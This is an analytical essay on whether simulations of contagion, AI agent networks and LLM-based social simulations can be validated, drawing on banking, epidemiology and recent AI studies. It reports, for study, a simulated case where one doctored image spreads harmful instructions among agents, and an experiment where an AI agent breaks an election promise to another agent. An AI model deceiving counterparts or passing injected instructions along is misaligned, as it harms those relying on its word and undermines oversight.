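Modellers often don't know which banks have lent to which. Balance sheets usually give each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not the names of its partners. With 100 banks there are 9,900 possible loans, and the balance sheets supply only 200 totals.

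Researchers have usually dealt with this by assuming that each bank spreads its lending as evenly as the totals allow. They call this the maximum entropy method because it adds as little information as possible to what the balance sheets contain. Suppose banks A and B each lend 10, and banks C and D each borrow 10. The method assumes that A and B each lend 5 to C and 5 to D, but A may in fact have lent all its money to C, and B all its money to D.

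If C fails and repays nothing, A and B lose 5 each under the even pattern, while under the real pattern A loses 10 and B loses nothing. If A and B each have a net worth of 7, neither fails under the even pattern, but A fails under the real one. If each has a net worth of 4, both fail under the even pattern, but only A fails under the real one. The method can therefore understate the chance that contagion starts and overstate how far it spreads.

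Comparisons with real data support this. Italian banks report the loans they make to one another, and one researcher ran the simulation with both the real links and the estimated ones. The estimates understated contagion when lenders lost a small share of their loans and overstated it when they lost a large share. In a Dutch comparison, the estimates only understated contagion.

Researchers have since found better ways to deal with the gaps in the loan data. Some enter the largest loans exactly and estimate the rest, and others generate many possible networks that fit the totals and report the range of results. Another method searches payment records for round sums that one bank sends to another and gets back the next day with a little interest. In Denmark, the loans found this way matched those that banks reported. The method works less well in the United States, where some banks pay the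 interest separately, and it can identify a loan only after the borrower has repaid it.

Better data would not have fixed the models in 2008, because they left out the main channels of contagion. But the lack of data did make lenders more nervous before Lehman failed, because nobody could work out who would be owed how much and when. Upper thinks that having the data and a simulation in place might have reduced this uncertainty.

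### Do hubs decide the outcome?

Conclusions about cascades also depend on how unevenly links are distributed. Suppose 10,000 firms have four links each, and a failure has a 20% chance of passing along any link in either direction. A failure that arrives by one link can leave by three others, so it causes 0.6 further failures on average (R = 0.6). Now suppose 9,900 of the firms have three links each and the remaining 100, the hubs, have 103 each. The average is still four, but about a quarter of all links lead to a hub, and a failed hub can pass the failure along 102 others. R rises to about 5.5. If the hubs cannot fail, R drops to 0.3.

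Much of the interest in hubs comes from the idea that many networks are scale-free, meaning that the share of members with k links is proportional to k^(−α), with α usually between 2 and 3. Members of such a network have no typical number of links, and a few have far more than the rest. The largest hubs have more links in larger networks, so in a large enough network R exceeds 1 even if the chance of transmission is tiny.

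Network scientists disagree about how common this pattern is, partly because they define it differently. Broido and Clauset, in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), tested nearly 1,000 networks of many kinds and found strong evidence of it in only a few. For most, a log-normal distribution, which also allows for hubs but has fewer extreme ones, fitted as well or better. Voitalov and colleagues replied in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that real data never follow a power law perfectly, and that scale-free networks are far from rare if the definition allows for deviations among members with few links.

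Banking researchers have also found different network structures. Glasserman and Young refer to the "prevalence" of power laws in financial networks. Amini (2016), in his slides on *Systemic Risk in Stochastic Financial Networks*, describes Austria's banking network as scale-free but Switzerland's as sparse and centralised. Upper cites evidence that small banks deal only with large ones, and that the large banks are closely linked to one another.

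The dispute matters little for a mapped network, since anyone can count the links and calculate R directly. It matters much more when a modeller assumes a scale-free pattern to fill in unobserved links, because the importance of hubs then comes from the assumption. The best-connected member is also not always the most dangerous. Glasserman and Young conclude that researchers have not yet found a compelling connection between the usual measures of a bank's place in the network and financial stability. A simulation of Mexican banks showed that the failure of some small banks could cause others to fail, although not large ones.

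Adding links can also make a network safer or more dangerous. Suppose ten banks each have a net worth of 5 and all owe one another large sums. If one bank loses less than 50, the other nine share what it cannot absorb and survive. If it loses more than 50, all ten fail, whereas only one would have failed without the links.

### Cascades among AI systems

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to AI agents, programs that act with some independence and increasingly interact with one another. They expect networks of these agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people, and they describe three kinds of danger.

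Errors can build up as AI systems pass information along. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first it answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly, but fewer than 60% after eight rewrites. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this rate is a poor guide to current systems.

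Harmful instructions can also spread. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation of up to a million agents in which one doctored image set off instructions that passed between agents in routine interactions. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the population, as happens when R is well above 1. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

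The network may change, for example if AI systems prefer to deal with other AI systems, or if a developer's update connects or disconnects many programs at once. That would change R, so an estimate from last year's network could be on the wrong side of the threshold.

Their third concern is that many agents may run on the same few underlying models, and so share the same flaws. A flaw in a shared model could affect all of its users at once, without having to spread from one to the next. The formula for the affected share changes to s = 1 − (1 − a)e^(−Rs), where a is the share of firms that fail at the start. For the 10,000 firms, it gives these results:

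| What fails first | Total failures, R = 0.9 | Total failures, R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | About 10 | About 11 in most cases, about 1,760 in 18% of cases |
| A supplier to 10% of firms | About 3,300 | About 4,500 |
| A supplier to 50% of firms | About 7,400 | About 7,900 |

The example exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that every customer of a failed supplier also fails, whereas many could wait out the outage or switch suppliers. But it shows that the error in R that was decisive for a single failure hardly matters when half the firms share a supplier. The supplier's market share matters instead, and it is much easier to measure. Evidence from finance is consistent with this, since shocks that hit many banks at once did more harm than single failures.

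### Which links could anyone measure?

Companies that sell access to AI models know who their customers are and how much each customer uses each model. Cloud companies know whose software runs in their data centres. Regulators could require both to report these links, as supervisors in Italy, Hungary and Mexico require banks to report loans to one another. Firms could also record which outages elsewhere stopped their own services, which would give a rough estimate of how likely a failure is to spread. Where agents communicate through a company's own systems, that company can log which agents contact which. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how often one agent passes a harmful instruction to another.

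Other links are much harder to observe. Anyone can run a freely downloadable model without appearing in a supplier's records. A firm may not know which model its supplier's supplier uses. Two models with different names may have learned the same mistake from overlapping training data, and nobody will notice until a case triggers it in both. Agents will also form new links in future, and there are no records yet of how people will react when many systems fail together. The missing data on people's reactions resembles the gap that most weakened the banking models.

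Hammond and colleagues recommend simulating AI networks, but they say the basic difficulty is making the simulations accurate enough to predict outcomes and still simple enough to analyse. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe research on the subject as just beginning. They identify risks from existing literature and from scenarios they constructed, such as an electricity grid run by AI agents. Such scenarios can suggest which links to look for, but cannot provide a value for R.

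### Is a warning without numbers enough?

A defender of these models can reply that the exact value of R doesn't matter. The qualitative warning, that a network can absorb many failures and then collapse after one more, holds for many kinds of network. It is useful to people who would otherwise take the absence of past collapses as proof of safety, and Upper thinks the banking models would already have made a big contribution if they reminded officials of this.

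The reply is right, but the warning applies equally to a network at R = 0.9 and one at R = 1.1, so a government can't use it to decide whether to spend a little or a lot on prevention. Upper also worries that a model could do harm by giving a false sense of security, as the 2007 conclusion that contagion was unlikely could easily have done.

The case for mapping the links is stronger. In his own work on German banks, Upper found that some banks appeared as possible sources of contagion however he specified the model. A supervisor can watch those banks more closely without trusting any estimate of the damage their failure would cause. Similarly, a list of the hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on one AI model would be useful even if nobody could simulate the effects of its failure, because those organisations could arrange a substitute in advance.

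A map also lets regulators set limits without estimating R. International rules now bar a bank from lending more than 25% of its capital to any other bank. If every bank obeys, the direct losses from a single default can't bring down a lender, because it would take at least four defaults at once to wipe out its capital. The rule doesn't offer the same protection against a panic.

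## Do language models make simulated people more trustworthy?

In the simulations of banks and of COVID-19, modellers had to decide in advance how people or firms would respond to trouble, and this was a major source of error or uncertainty. Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models to generate these responses instead. They describe a person and a situation, ask the model what that person would do, and feed the answer back into the simulation. They hope these agents will respond sensibly to situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

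### How to build a language-model agent

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, describe a typical simulated social network of 100 agents. Each agent has a persona, here a short biography and a position on regulating advanced AI, from strongly against to strongly in favour. The schedule gives every agent a 30% chance of becoming active in each of 15 rounds. When an agent is active, the program sends the language model a prompt containing the agent's persona, its memory of the last two rounds and up to five recent posts by its direct contacts. The model must choose whether to post, repost, reply or do nothing, and give a brief reason. The program adds any new message to the network, where the agent's contacts may see it when they next become active. One run involves about 450 such choices.

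More elaborate agents can retrieve old memories, plan their day and change objects around them, for example by marking a toilet as occupied. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, trace the current enthusiasm to a 2023 study in which agents lived in a virtual town like the one in the computer game *The Sims*, kept daily routines, gossiped and formed relationships.

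Critics had long complained that agent-based models reduce people to followers of simple rules, and that modellers often picked the rules because they seemed sensible. Using language models to simulate people was meant to address this. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so nobody has to write a rule for every situation an agent might meet.

But simulations that use language models still contain assumptions about behaviour. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that these assumptions move into the prompt, the schedule and the interface, where they are harder to check. In the imitation model of how an AI tool spreads, a single number, b, set the strength of imitation, and a modeller could halve it to see what happened. A language-model agent may also imitate its colleagues, but it has no such number for the modeller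 to change.

### The evidence in favour

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several impressive results. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents and had it answer in their place. They reported that its answers closely reproduced the links between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes in several subgroups of the population.

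Wu and several of the same colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4 on a game in which each player picks a number and tries to come closest to two-thirds of the average choice. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33. GPT-4's choices clustered at 33, 50 and 66, as human choices do.

In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with about 1,000 real people. The Explore Policy proposal relies on agents of this kind. Researchers can test them directly by putting the same questions to a person and to that person's agent. The share of answers that match is hard to interpret without two baselines. The first is how consistently people answer when asked twice, since no agent can be expected to match a person better than that person does. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 60% has achieved three-quarters of what is possible. The second is the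 score of an agent that knows only the person's age, sex and politics. If that agent matches 55%, the interview has added little.

Even a high score on such a test is evidence only about individuals answering alone. Larooij and Törnberg left the interview study out of their review because its agents don't influence one another. Riots and bank runs depend on how people react to each other, which a questionnaire doesn't measure.

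The survey results have also been hard to rely on. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues compared answers generated by ChatGPT with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The averages were close, but checking only the averages would have missed other problems. The artificial answers varied much less than the real ones, and analyses based on them often led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about which characteristics go with which opinions. The same prompt also gave different results at different times.

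### What researchers have accepted as validation

In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched a bibliographic database for studies that simulate several interacting language-model agents that are supposed to behave like people. Thirty-five studies qualified, including preprints. One person classified them all, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation.

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main evidence. Some asked human judges whether the agents seemed believable, and others asked a language model, sometimes the same kind that had produced the behaviour. Others noted that the simulation resembled a familiar social pattern, such as people with similar opinions clustering together. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based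 work.

The comparisons between simulated and real people often tested the wrong thing. To learn how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, a modeller needs agents that share posts and form ties as real users do. Showing that the agents' posts read like human writing does little to establish this. Judges struggle to tell the agents' messages from people's, but statistical analysis shows that the agents often write longer, more polite and more articulate ones.

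Larooij and Törnberg give several reasons to think that language models could make validation harder. Nobody can trace why a model with billions of parameters gave a particular answer, and it may answer differently next time. Language models often portray social groups as exaggerated stereotypes. They can also behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data, which is a serious problem when simulating a society with no historical precedent. In their 2025 preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, they wrote that there was reason to believe that language models "will exacerbate" the old problems. The journal version uses "may", which fits the evidence better because a review of current practice can't show what careful researchers could achieve.

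Cost is another obstacle. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the language model. With 100 tokens (word fragments) going in and 100 coming out per call, a run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one at June 2025 prices. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with the better one. Their review gives half a million dollars for the better model, which doesn't match its own prices. Edeling's team ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each policy, and that many runs at $100 each would cost $300,000.

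Most of the studies reported a single run. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that 20 of 21 studies had done at least some sensitivity analysis, because testing a second prompt is a different check from repeating the same simulation many times. Their sample also consists of papers from leading conferences and other highly cited work, and nine of the 20 studies varied only one aspect of the simulation. Neither finding suggests that thorough testing is common.

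### The same persona in a different layout

Ye and colleagues tested how much a detail of the prompt can matter. They had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. The team ran every condition 30 times.

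Every persona said that the agent was strategic and wanted to maximise its own payoff. The team changed only the layout, presenting this as a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two agents with the same layout played each other, agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The team repeated the experiment with three other models:

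| Language model | Largest difference in cooperation between layouts |
|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5 | About 77 points |
| gpt-5.2 | 76 points |
| gemini-2.5-flash | About 36 points |
| deepseek-v3.2 | About 1 point |

The model deepseek-v3.2 played consistently across layouts, so someone who had used only that model would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. Its consistency is no evidence that it plays as people do, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every layout.

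Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, in which small differences grow as agents respond to one another. This could happen, for example, when two agents copy each other's previous move. If both cooperate in the first round, they cooperate throughout. If only one cooperates, they take turns defecting and the cooperation rate falls to 50%. If both defect, they never cooperate.

The experiment supports this explanation only in part. The team also had gpt-5.2 play against an opponent that always cooperated, so that cooperating earned three points a round and defecting earned five. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose, the largest gap possible, so the table agents must have defected practically every time and the prose agents practically never. Layout therefore changed behaviour completely without any feedback between agents. The list agents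 earned 1.46 points less than the table agents, so they defected in about 27% of rounds. Interaction may have magnified their difference from the prose agents, since that gap grew from 27 percentage points to 76 when two similar agents played each other.

Two other changes mattered less. Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, generally increased cooperation. People might also react to that wording, so the increase isn't necessarily a fault. Showing the history of the game as a table or a story usually changed the cooperation rate by less than ten points.

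The layout of a persona description doesn't correspond to anything about the person described. If the layout determines whether simulated agents cooperate, the simulation can't support a claim about whether people would. Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to run a robustness audit, a systematic check of whether a conclusion survives reasonable changes to the design, before making such a claim.

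This kind of sensitivity may also help explain why published studies disagree. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with opponents who defected up to 30% of the time. In another, language models refused to cooperate again after a betrayal. In a third, most models used up a shared resource that they needed to preserve. The studies used different games, prompts and models, and any of these differences could be responsible. The first study also found that Llama 3 was much more exploitative than Llama 2, so findings about one version may not hold for the next.

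### Echo chambers in a network of 100 agents

Ye and colleagues also used their simulated social network to study echo chambers, in which people mostly interact with those who share their views. They kept each agent's opinion fixed and measured who replied to or reposted whom. They built three starting networks. Each agent had the same number of contacts in all three, but the networks differed in how likely contacts were to agree. Their scale for this runs from zero, where agents are linked regardless of their views, to one, where agents are linked only to those who agree with them.

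| Starting network | Agreement between contacts at the start | Agreement between agents who interacted | Interactions within the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low similarity | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.14 | 46% |
| Medium similarity | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.25 | 54% |
| High similarity | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.29 | 54% |

A modest change at the start therefore moved the simulation from mostly mixed interactions to mostly like-minded ones. But the pattern of contacts, unlike the layout of a persona, is a real feature of a society and ought to affect the result. Ye and colleagues conclude that a claim about echo chambers should be limited to the kinds of network in which the simulation produces echo chambers. To apply the claim to a real platform, a researcher would have to measure how similar its users are to their contacts.

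The team then varied which agents had the most contacts. When supporters of regulation held these positions, 76% of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 69% when opponents held them. Both networks had the same medium level of starting similarity as the earlier network, where the figure was 54%. Networks with similar summary statistics may therefore behave quite differently, unless the two comparisons differed in some other way.

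Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the like-minded share from 54% to 57%. Doubling the length of their memory or making them active more often had no significant effect, although Ye and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the result is robust to either change. Because no agent could change its mind, the experiment can't show whether such networks make opinions more extreme.

### Too many average people

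Language-model agents tend to differ from one another less than real people do. Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona". They attribute it to training, which rewards predicting likely text and so favours common views and expressions over rare ones. In the number-guessing game, GPT-4 rarely chose any but the popular numbers, whereas people's choices were much more spread out. In a simulated evacuation, individual agents took surprisingly similar paths.

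In a review of 21 studies, 14 had some human evidence to compare with. All 14 checked whether the average behaviour matched, and it did in seven, partly did in five and didn't in two. Only nine of the 14 looked at variety in behaviour, and seven of those found less of it than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions whose answers depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise or when a market tips. Only four of these had checked both the average and the variety.

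Granovetter's riot model shows how too little variation among simulated people can reverse a prediction. In his crowd with an average threshold of 25, the riot spread only when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. Suppose the real standard deviation is 14, and a language model produces agents with the right average but a standard deviation of seven. The real crowd riots, but the simulated crowd does not, because almost nobody in it has a threshold low enough to start. A survey comparing the two averages would not reveal the error.

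Wu and colleagues suggest that when a simulation gets the average right but has little variety, researchers can still draw qualitative conclusions about groups, though not about individuals or exact proportions. That seems reasonable for a question such as which of two prices buyers prefer, but it is too generous for the riot, where a few unusual people determine whether anything happens at all. Their more important advice is that the required variety depends on the question.

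Agents may also influence each other too strongly. In OASIS, a simulation of social media platforms, later agents followed an early like or dislike on a comment, as people do on Reddit, but the effect was stronger among the agents. Such errors can grow over many rounds, since each agent reacts to others that are also too easily influenced.

### Who speaks first, and who already knows

Li and Tao's main argument is that even perfect copies of individual people wouldn't be enough to make a simulation trustworthy, because the simulation also has to determine when the copies act and what they know. They rely on other researchers' work and report no experiments of their own, but the logic is sound.

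Many programs let agents act one after another in a fixed order. Suppose one agent supports a new law, another opposes it, and eight undecided agents adopt the first opinion they read. If the supporter posts first and everybody reads that post, the group ends up nine to one in favour, but if the opponent posts first, the same agents end up nine to one against. In real life people read different things at different times, and nobody knows the exact order, so a modeller should check whether the conclusion holds under other orders.

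The information agents start with can matter just as much. Modellers often introduce an event by describing it in every agent's prompt. Li and Tao object that this treats people as aware of information as soon as it exists. Suppose half of the eligible people who hear about a new benefit apply for it, but only 20% have heard of it after a month. Then 10% will have applied, while a simulation that informs every agent at once will predict 50%. The error would be easy to miss because each agent's decision would look sensible.

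The results also depend on which people are simulated. A program that picks each agent's age and occupation separately may match the census on both and still produce 20-year-old pensioners. Matching the combinations solves that problem, but doesn't show what people with those characteristics believe. Limited budgets also keep many simulations small. If one person in 1,000 in a town is willing to start a riot, a random sample of 300 residents has a 74% chance of including none of them, so most simulations of that size would show a calm town.

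### When the model has read the answer

A language model may reproduce a social pattern because the pattern appeared in its training data, a problem researchers call leakage. In one simulated epidemic, agents stayed at home or quarantined, much as people did during COVID-19. The agents may have reasoned about disease as people do, or the model may only have reproduced accounts of the pandemic from its training data. Similarly, GPT-4's guesses in the number game could reflect published discussions of the game.

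Larooij and Törnberg, citing work by Barrie and Törnberg, see a serious risk in validating simulated agents against well-known social patterns. A better-known pattern is easier to check a simulation against, but the language model is also more likely to have read about it. Fourteen of the 35 studies in their review used such patterns as a main form of validation.

Leakage also weakens tests on past events. Training the language model is part of building the simulation, so events described in its training data can't provide an out-of-sample test. Wu and colleagues warn that removing names and dates from a prompt may not help, because the model can often still identify the event. Researchers can list the data they used to build an ordinary agent-based model, but they can't list the training data of most commercial language models.

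Leakage is usually hard to prove, and a match with past data isn't worthless just because leakage is possible. But it would be more informative to compare an agent's performance on famous experiments with its performance on experiments whose results had not been published when the model's training ended than to reproduce another classic result. An agent that reasons about the situation should do well on both, whereas one that recalls the literature should do worse on the newer ones.

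### Can better agents answer the objections?

Defenders of the method can reply that many of these faults come from building agents lazily. When agents are built from a few demographic facts, the language model has to fill in the rest, so they fall back on stereotypes. Detailed interviews or records of real behaviour should give them more variety. One shopping simulation gave its agents part of real customers' purchase histories and checked whether they chose the products those customers later bought. This properly tests individual behaviour, provided the later purchases were not in the model's training data.

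Better data on individuals would reduce the problem of average people, but it wouldn't determine the order in which simulated people act or how they learn of events. Li and Tao add that training a model on people's accounts of their motives may improve how an agent explains itself without making its behavior match its explanations when incentives change. Lucas's objection applies here too, since an interview records only what somebody thinks under present conditions.

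Another reply is to have the agents replicate many experiments on people before anyone trusts their predictions about new ones. Researchers have already tried this with games that measure trust and fairness. It is a much better standard than asking judges whether agents are believable, and it can reveal which kinds of question a model handles badly. At least some of the experiments must be unpublished, so that the model can't have seen the results in training. The new question must also resemble the ones that the agents got right. Correctly predicting how strangers divide money is weak evidence that the agents can predict how a town would react to losing most of its jobs.

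Mixing coded rules with language models may be the most practical approach. HiSim, which simulates how opinions spread in online movements, uses a language model for 300 core users and simpler rules for the other 700. OASIS uses ordinary code to set when agents are active and which posts they see. Rules reduce the computing needed to run a simulation repeatedly, and anyone can inspect the rules.

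The risk is that rules will determine the result and the language model will only supply dialogue. Li and Tao call such agents "narrative wrappers" around dynamics that the programmer chose in advance. They still prefer explicit rules, because they think leaving them out only hides the assumptions. A modeller can find out how much the language model contributes by replacing it with a simple rule and running the simulation again. HiSim's developers compared their system with conventional agent-based models. If the policy conclusion stays the same, it doesn't depend on the language model, and officials can examine the simpler version. If it changes, the modeller needs evidence that the language model's choices are closer to real people's than the rule's are, which plausible conversation doesn't provide.

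## Can a simulation of a society full of AI systems be tested?

It is doubtful that language models can stand in for people in a simulation. But in a society where AI systems do much of the work, deciding and communicating that people now do, many of the participants would be AI systems, and researchers can put those systems themselves into the experiment.

### When AI systems play themselves

Advocates of such experiments divide the arrival of AI in society into two steps. First, developers place agents with certain properties in certain positions, such as buyers for a supermarket chain. Then the agents interact with one another and with everyone else, which may change society in ways no developer chose. Most safety research concerns the first step and tries to make each agent honest or obedient. Experiments with whole populations of agents would address the second. Researchers could test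 whether a group does better when its agents can make binding promises, or what happens when one agent in ten is unusually aggressive. Theory alone might miss effects that appear only in large, detailed settings.

The advocates admit that the obstacles are serious. Researchers can afford to try only a tiny share of the possible starting conditions. Twenty yes-or-no choices about the agents and their surroundings give more than a million combinations. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that a run with 100 agents and a capable model would cost $100, so trying each combination once would cost over $100 million. If small differences in starting conditions lead to very different outcomes, researchers may learn little about the other combinations from the few hundred they do try.

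Realism can also conflict with safety, because agents need money and internet access to do some of the things that matter most, and with both they can do real damage. One reply is that experiments can leave out much of the outside world, because AI agents act so quickly that they would deal mostly with one another. This is plausible for automated trading but less so for gradual disempowerment, which depends on jobs, elections and courts that move at human speed. Large experiments also produce more messages than people can read, so researchers need AI to help interpret the results and then have to check its interpretations.

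Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran a small experiment of this kind in 24 separate worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent starts with 38 units of energy, loses three a day plus 0.08 for every call to its language model, and drops out when it has none left. The only new energy comes from three daily cybersecurity puzzles, which yield 14, 22 and 34 units when solved. The agents can send messages, give one another energy and elect a leader, but nobody instructs them to trade, cooperate or keep their word.

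In a preliminary world without puzzles, agents talked and voted but never gave one another energy. Once there were puzzles to compete for, they made loans, rescued agents that were about to run out of energy, and offered access to puzzles in return for votes. The main experiment compared six worlds in which the elected leader assigned the puzzles with six in which the leader had only a title and the computer assigned them at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the work assigned so far and one for energy. Giving the leader real power raised this measure by 0.085. A difference at least that large appears in only 10 of the 400 possible ways of dividing up the worlds. Leaders with real power also gave themselves more of the work, but their worlds had fewer days with no work assigned.

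Zhang and Shang also checked the agents' words against the program's records. A search for promise-like wording found 169 candidates, but these included requests and hypothetical remarks. The researchers therefore counted a promise only if it named the recipient, the task and the election, and then looked up who received the work. One agent offered another a puzzle in return for support, won the election, left its supporter out when assigning the work, and later admitted breaking the promise.

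This is direct evidence about how these models behave in these worlds, which a simulation of human voters cannot offer. But Zhang and Shang did not compare their worlds with any population of agents in commercial use, where agents work for different owners under contracts and laws. The results may also depend on how capable the agents are. Across the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved only 62 puzzles, about five per world. Six agents used about 29 units of energy a day, and could have earned 70 by solving the day's three puzzles. Agents that could solve them all would have had energy to spare, and might have had no reason to lend it or rescue anyone.

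One of Zhang and Shang's own variations supports this worry. In four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, the agents made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where it did. The agents in these four worlds still competed for the puzzles and traded votes for access to them.

### When language models play companies

Most questions about AI and society also involve firms, customers and governments, so a simulation needs stand-ins for them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to advertise their models. Language models play six developers, a regulator and several kinds of investor, each making decisions once a month for 40 months. Fixed rules govern the press, the scoring and 51 groups of customers.

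Dave and colleagues asked what happens when evaluators keep test questions secret so that developers cannot tailor models to them. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched. Secrecy narrowed this gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

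The explanation lies in how the questions weight different skills. Suppose a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its public score is 60.5. If the secret questions weight the two equally, the score rises to 65, although the model is no better and its users are no happier. In the simulation, developers put more effort into reasoning than into knowledge because most benchmarks rewarded it, so any shift of weight towards reasoning raised their models' scores.

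The team tested this result more thoroughly than most. They replaced the language models with simple rules and got the same direction of change on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. They repeated the experiment with two other language models. When they kept the questions secret without changing the weights, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. They also multiplied the developers' final abilities by the change in weights, which gave the right direction for all 13 benchmarks. The same calculation with the developers' starting abilities gave the wrong direction for three, so the simulated years of competition contributed something.

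All of these checks compare the simulation with itself. They show which assumptions produce the result, and some of them matter a good deal. When the market began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When the team counted only customers who cared greatly about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. Dave and colleagues place their evidence at the lower levels of a scale whose top level is predicting new real-world data, and they write that the simulation "predicts no real market".

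Researchers could, however, test the simulation's result by measuring whether the secret questions in a real benchmark reward different skills from the public ones, and whether scores then drift away from users' experience. The result would be wrong if the benchmark's weighting of skills shifted towards developers' strengths but the gap between scores and users' experience did not grow.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) claim in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* that insurance against AI failures would speed up the adoption of AI and leave firms better off. Their simulation has 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI suppliers and four private insurers. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides for each firm whether to adopt AI and whether to insure it. The losses are partly based on real mistakes. An AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as tidying folders and drafting emails, in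 a sealed-off workspace, and a set of rules turned its mistakes into sums of money.

After 300 simulated days, 84% of firms used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. Thirteen firms went bankrupt in three runs without insurance, and four in three runs with it. The difference in adoption has a p-value of 0.025, which only means that the simulation's random numbers are unlikely to explain it. A thousand more runs would make the p-value smaller without adding information about real firms.

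Yuan and colleagues list more than a dozen tests as validation, but several could hardly have failed. One confirms that each firm saw three suppliers at a time, which is the limit set in the program, so the test is verification rather than validation. Another shows that an S-shaped curve fits adoption better than a straight line, as it would in almost any model where adoption starts slowly and stops when no firms are left to adopt.

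Other checks do draw on outside evidence. Based on European statistics, the team expected large firms to adopt AI more than medium-sized ones, and medium-sized ones more than small ones. This order held in 61% of the later rounds, compared with the 17% expected by chance, though in one of the three runs it held in only 33%. Firms in digital industries also adopted earlier, as expected. These checks are useful for detecting absurd behavior in the simulated firms, but many models could pass them, including one in which insurance has no effect.

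The study offers no real-world counterpart to its main comparison, between a market with insurance and one without. The nearest evidence is an experiment in Ghana in which rainfall insurance led to more investment in risky production. The simulation also leaves out two well-known problems with insurance, that insured firms can become more careless and that the firms most likely to have accidents can be especially keen to buy cover. A regulator would want to know about both before subsidising such a market.

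### An equation that credits AI with past growth

Real economic data can make a model look better tested than it is. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, describe their work as agent-based, but no agent in it meets another. People share resources equally, AI agents do the same, and formulas give the total output. The simplest version is

Y = φ · N^α · R^(1−α),

where Y is a country's output, N its number of workers, R its capital, α the share of income that goes to labour and φ a measure of efficiency. Qian and Liu used Chinese figures for 2010 to set φ at about 90.

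Qian and Liu then applied the formula to the capital stock of 2019. It gives an output of $9.0 trillion, 38% below the actual $14.6 trillion, so the baseline model failed an out-of-sample test, though they did not present it as one. Ordinary technical progress and rising prices could explain much of the shortfall. But to estimate how efficient AI is, Qian and Liu assumed that China already had 100 million AI agents in 2019, using a tenth of its capital, and credited them with all the output that the formula could not explain. On these assumptions, AI agents produced about 40% of China's output that year, and the efficiency figure for AI is 481, more than five times the human one.

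In the model, AI agents working as independent producers then raise output a great deal, which repeats the assumption. The formula also assumes that the gains from connecting the agents grow with the square of their number. The abstract describes growth "far exceeding the simple sum of individual contributions", but in the simulation with human–AI collaboration, connecting the agents adds 0.15% to output in the first year and 0.40% after 20 years.

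None of these four teams compared a prediction with later events. Yuan and colleagues matched broad patterns that were already known, and Qian and Liu used national accounts to choose their parameters. Zhang and Shang observed real AI systems, but only in worlds they had built.

### What nobody can check yet

No society has yet handed most of its work and decisions to AI, so there is no record for calibrating a simulation of one and no data to hold back for a test. Economists, by contrast, could compare Austria's simulated output with decades of figures, and epidemiologists received new data every week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls AI's effects on society "fundamentally challenging to characterize" with high confidence, because they are diffuse and affect whole systems. It describes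 assessing loss of control over AI as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

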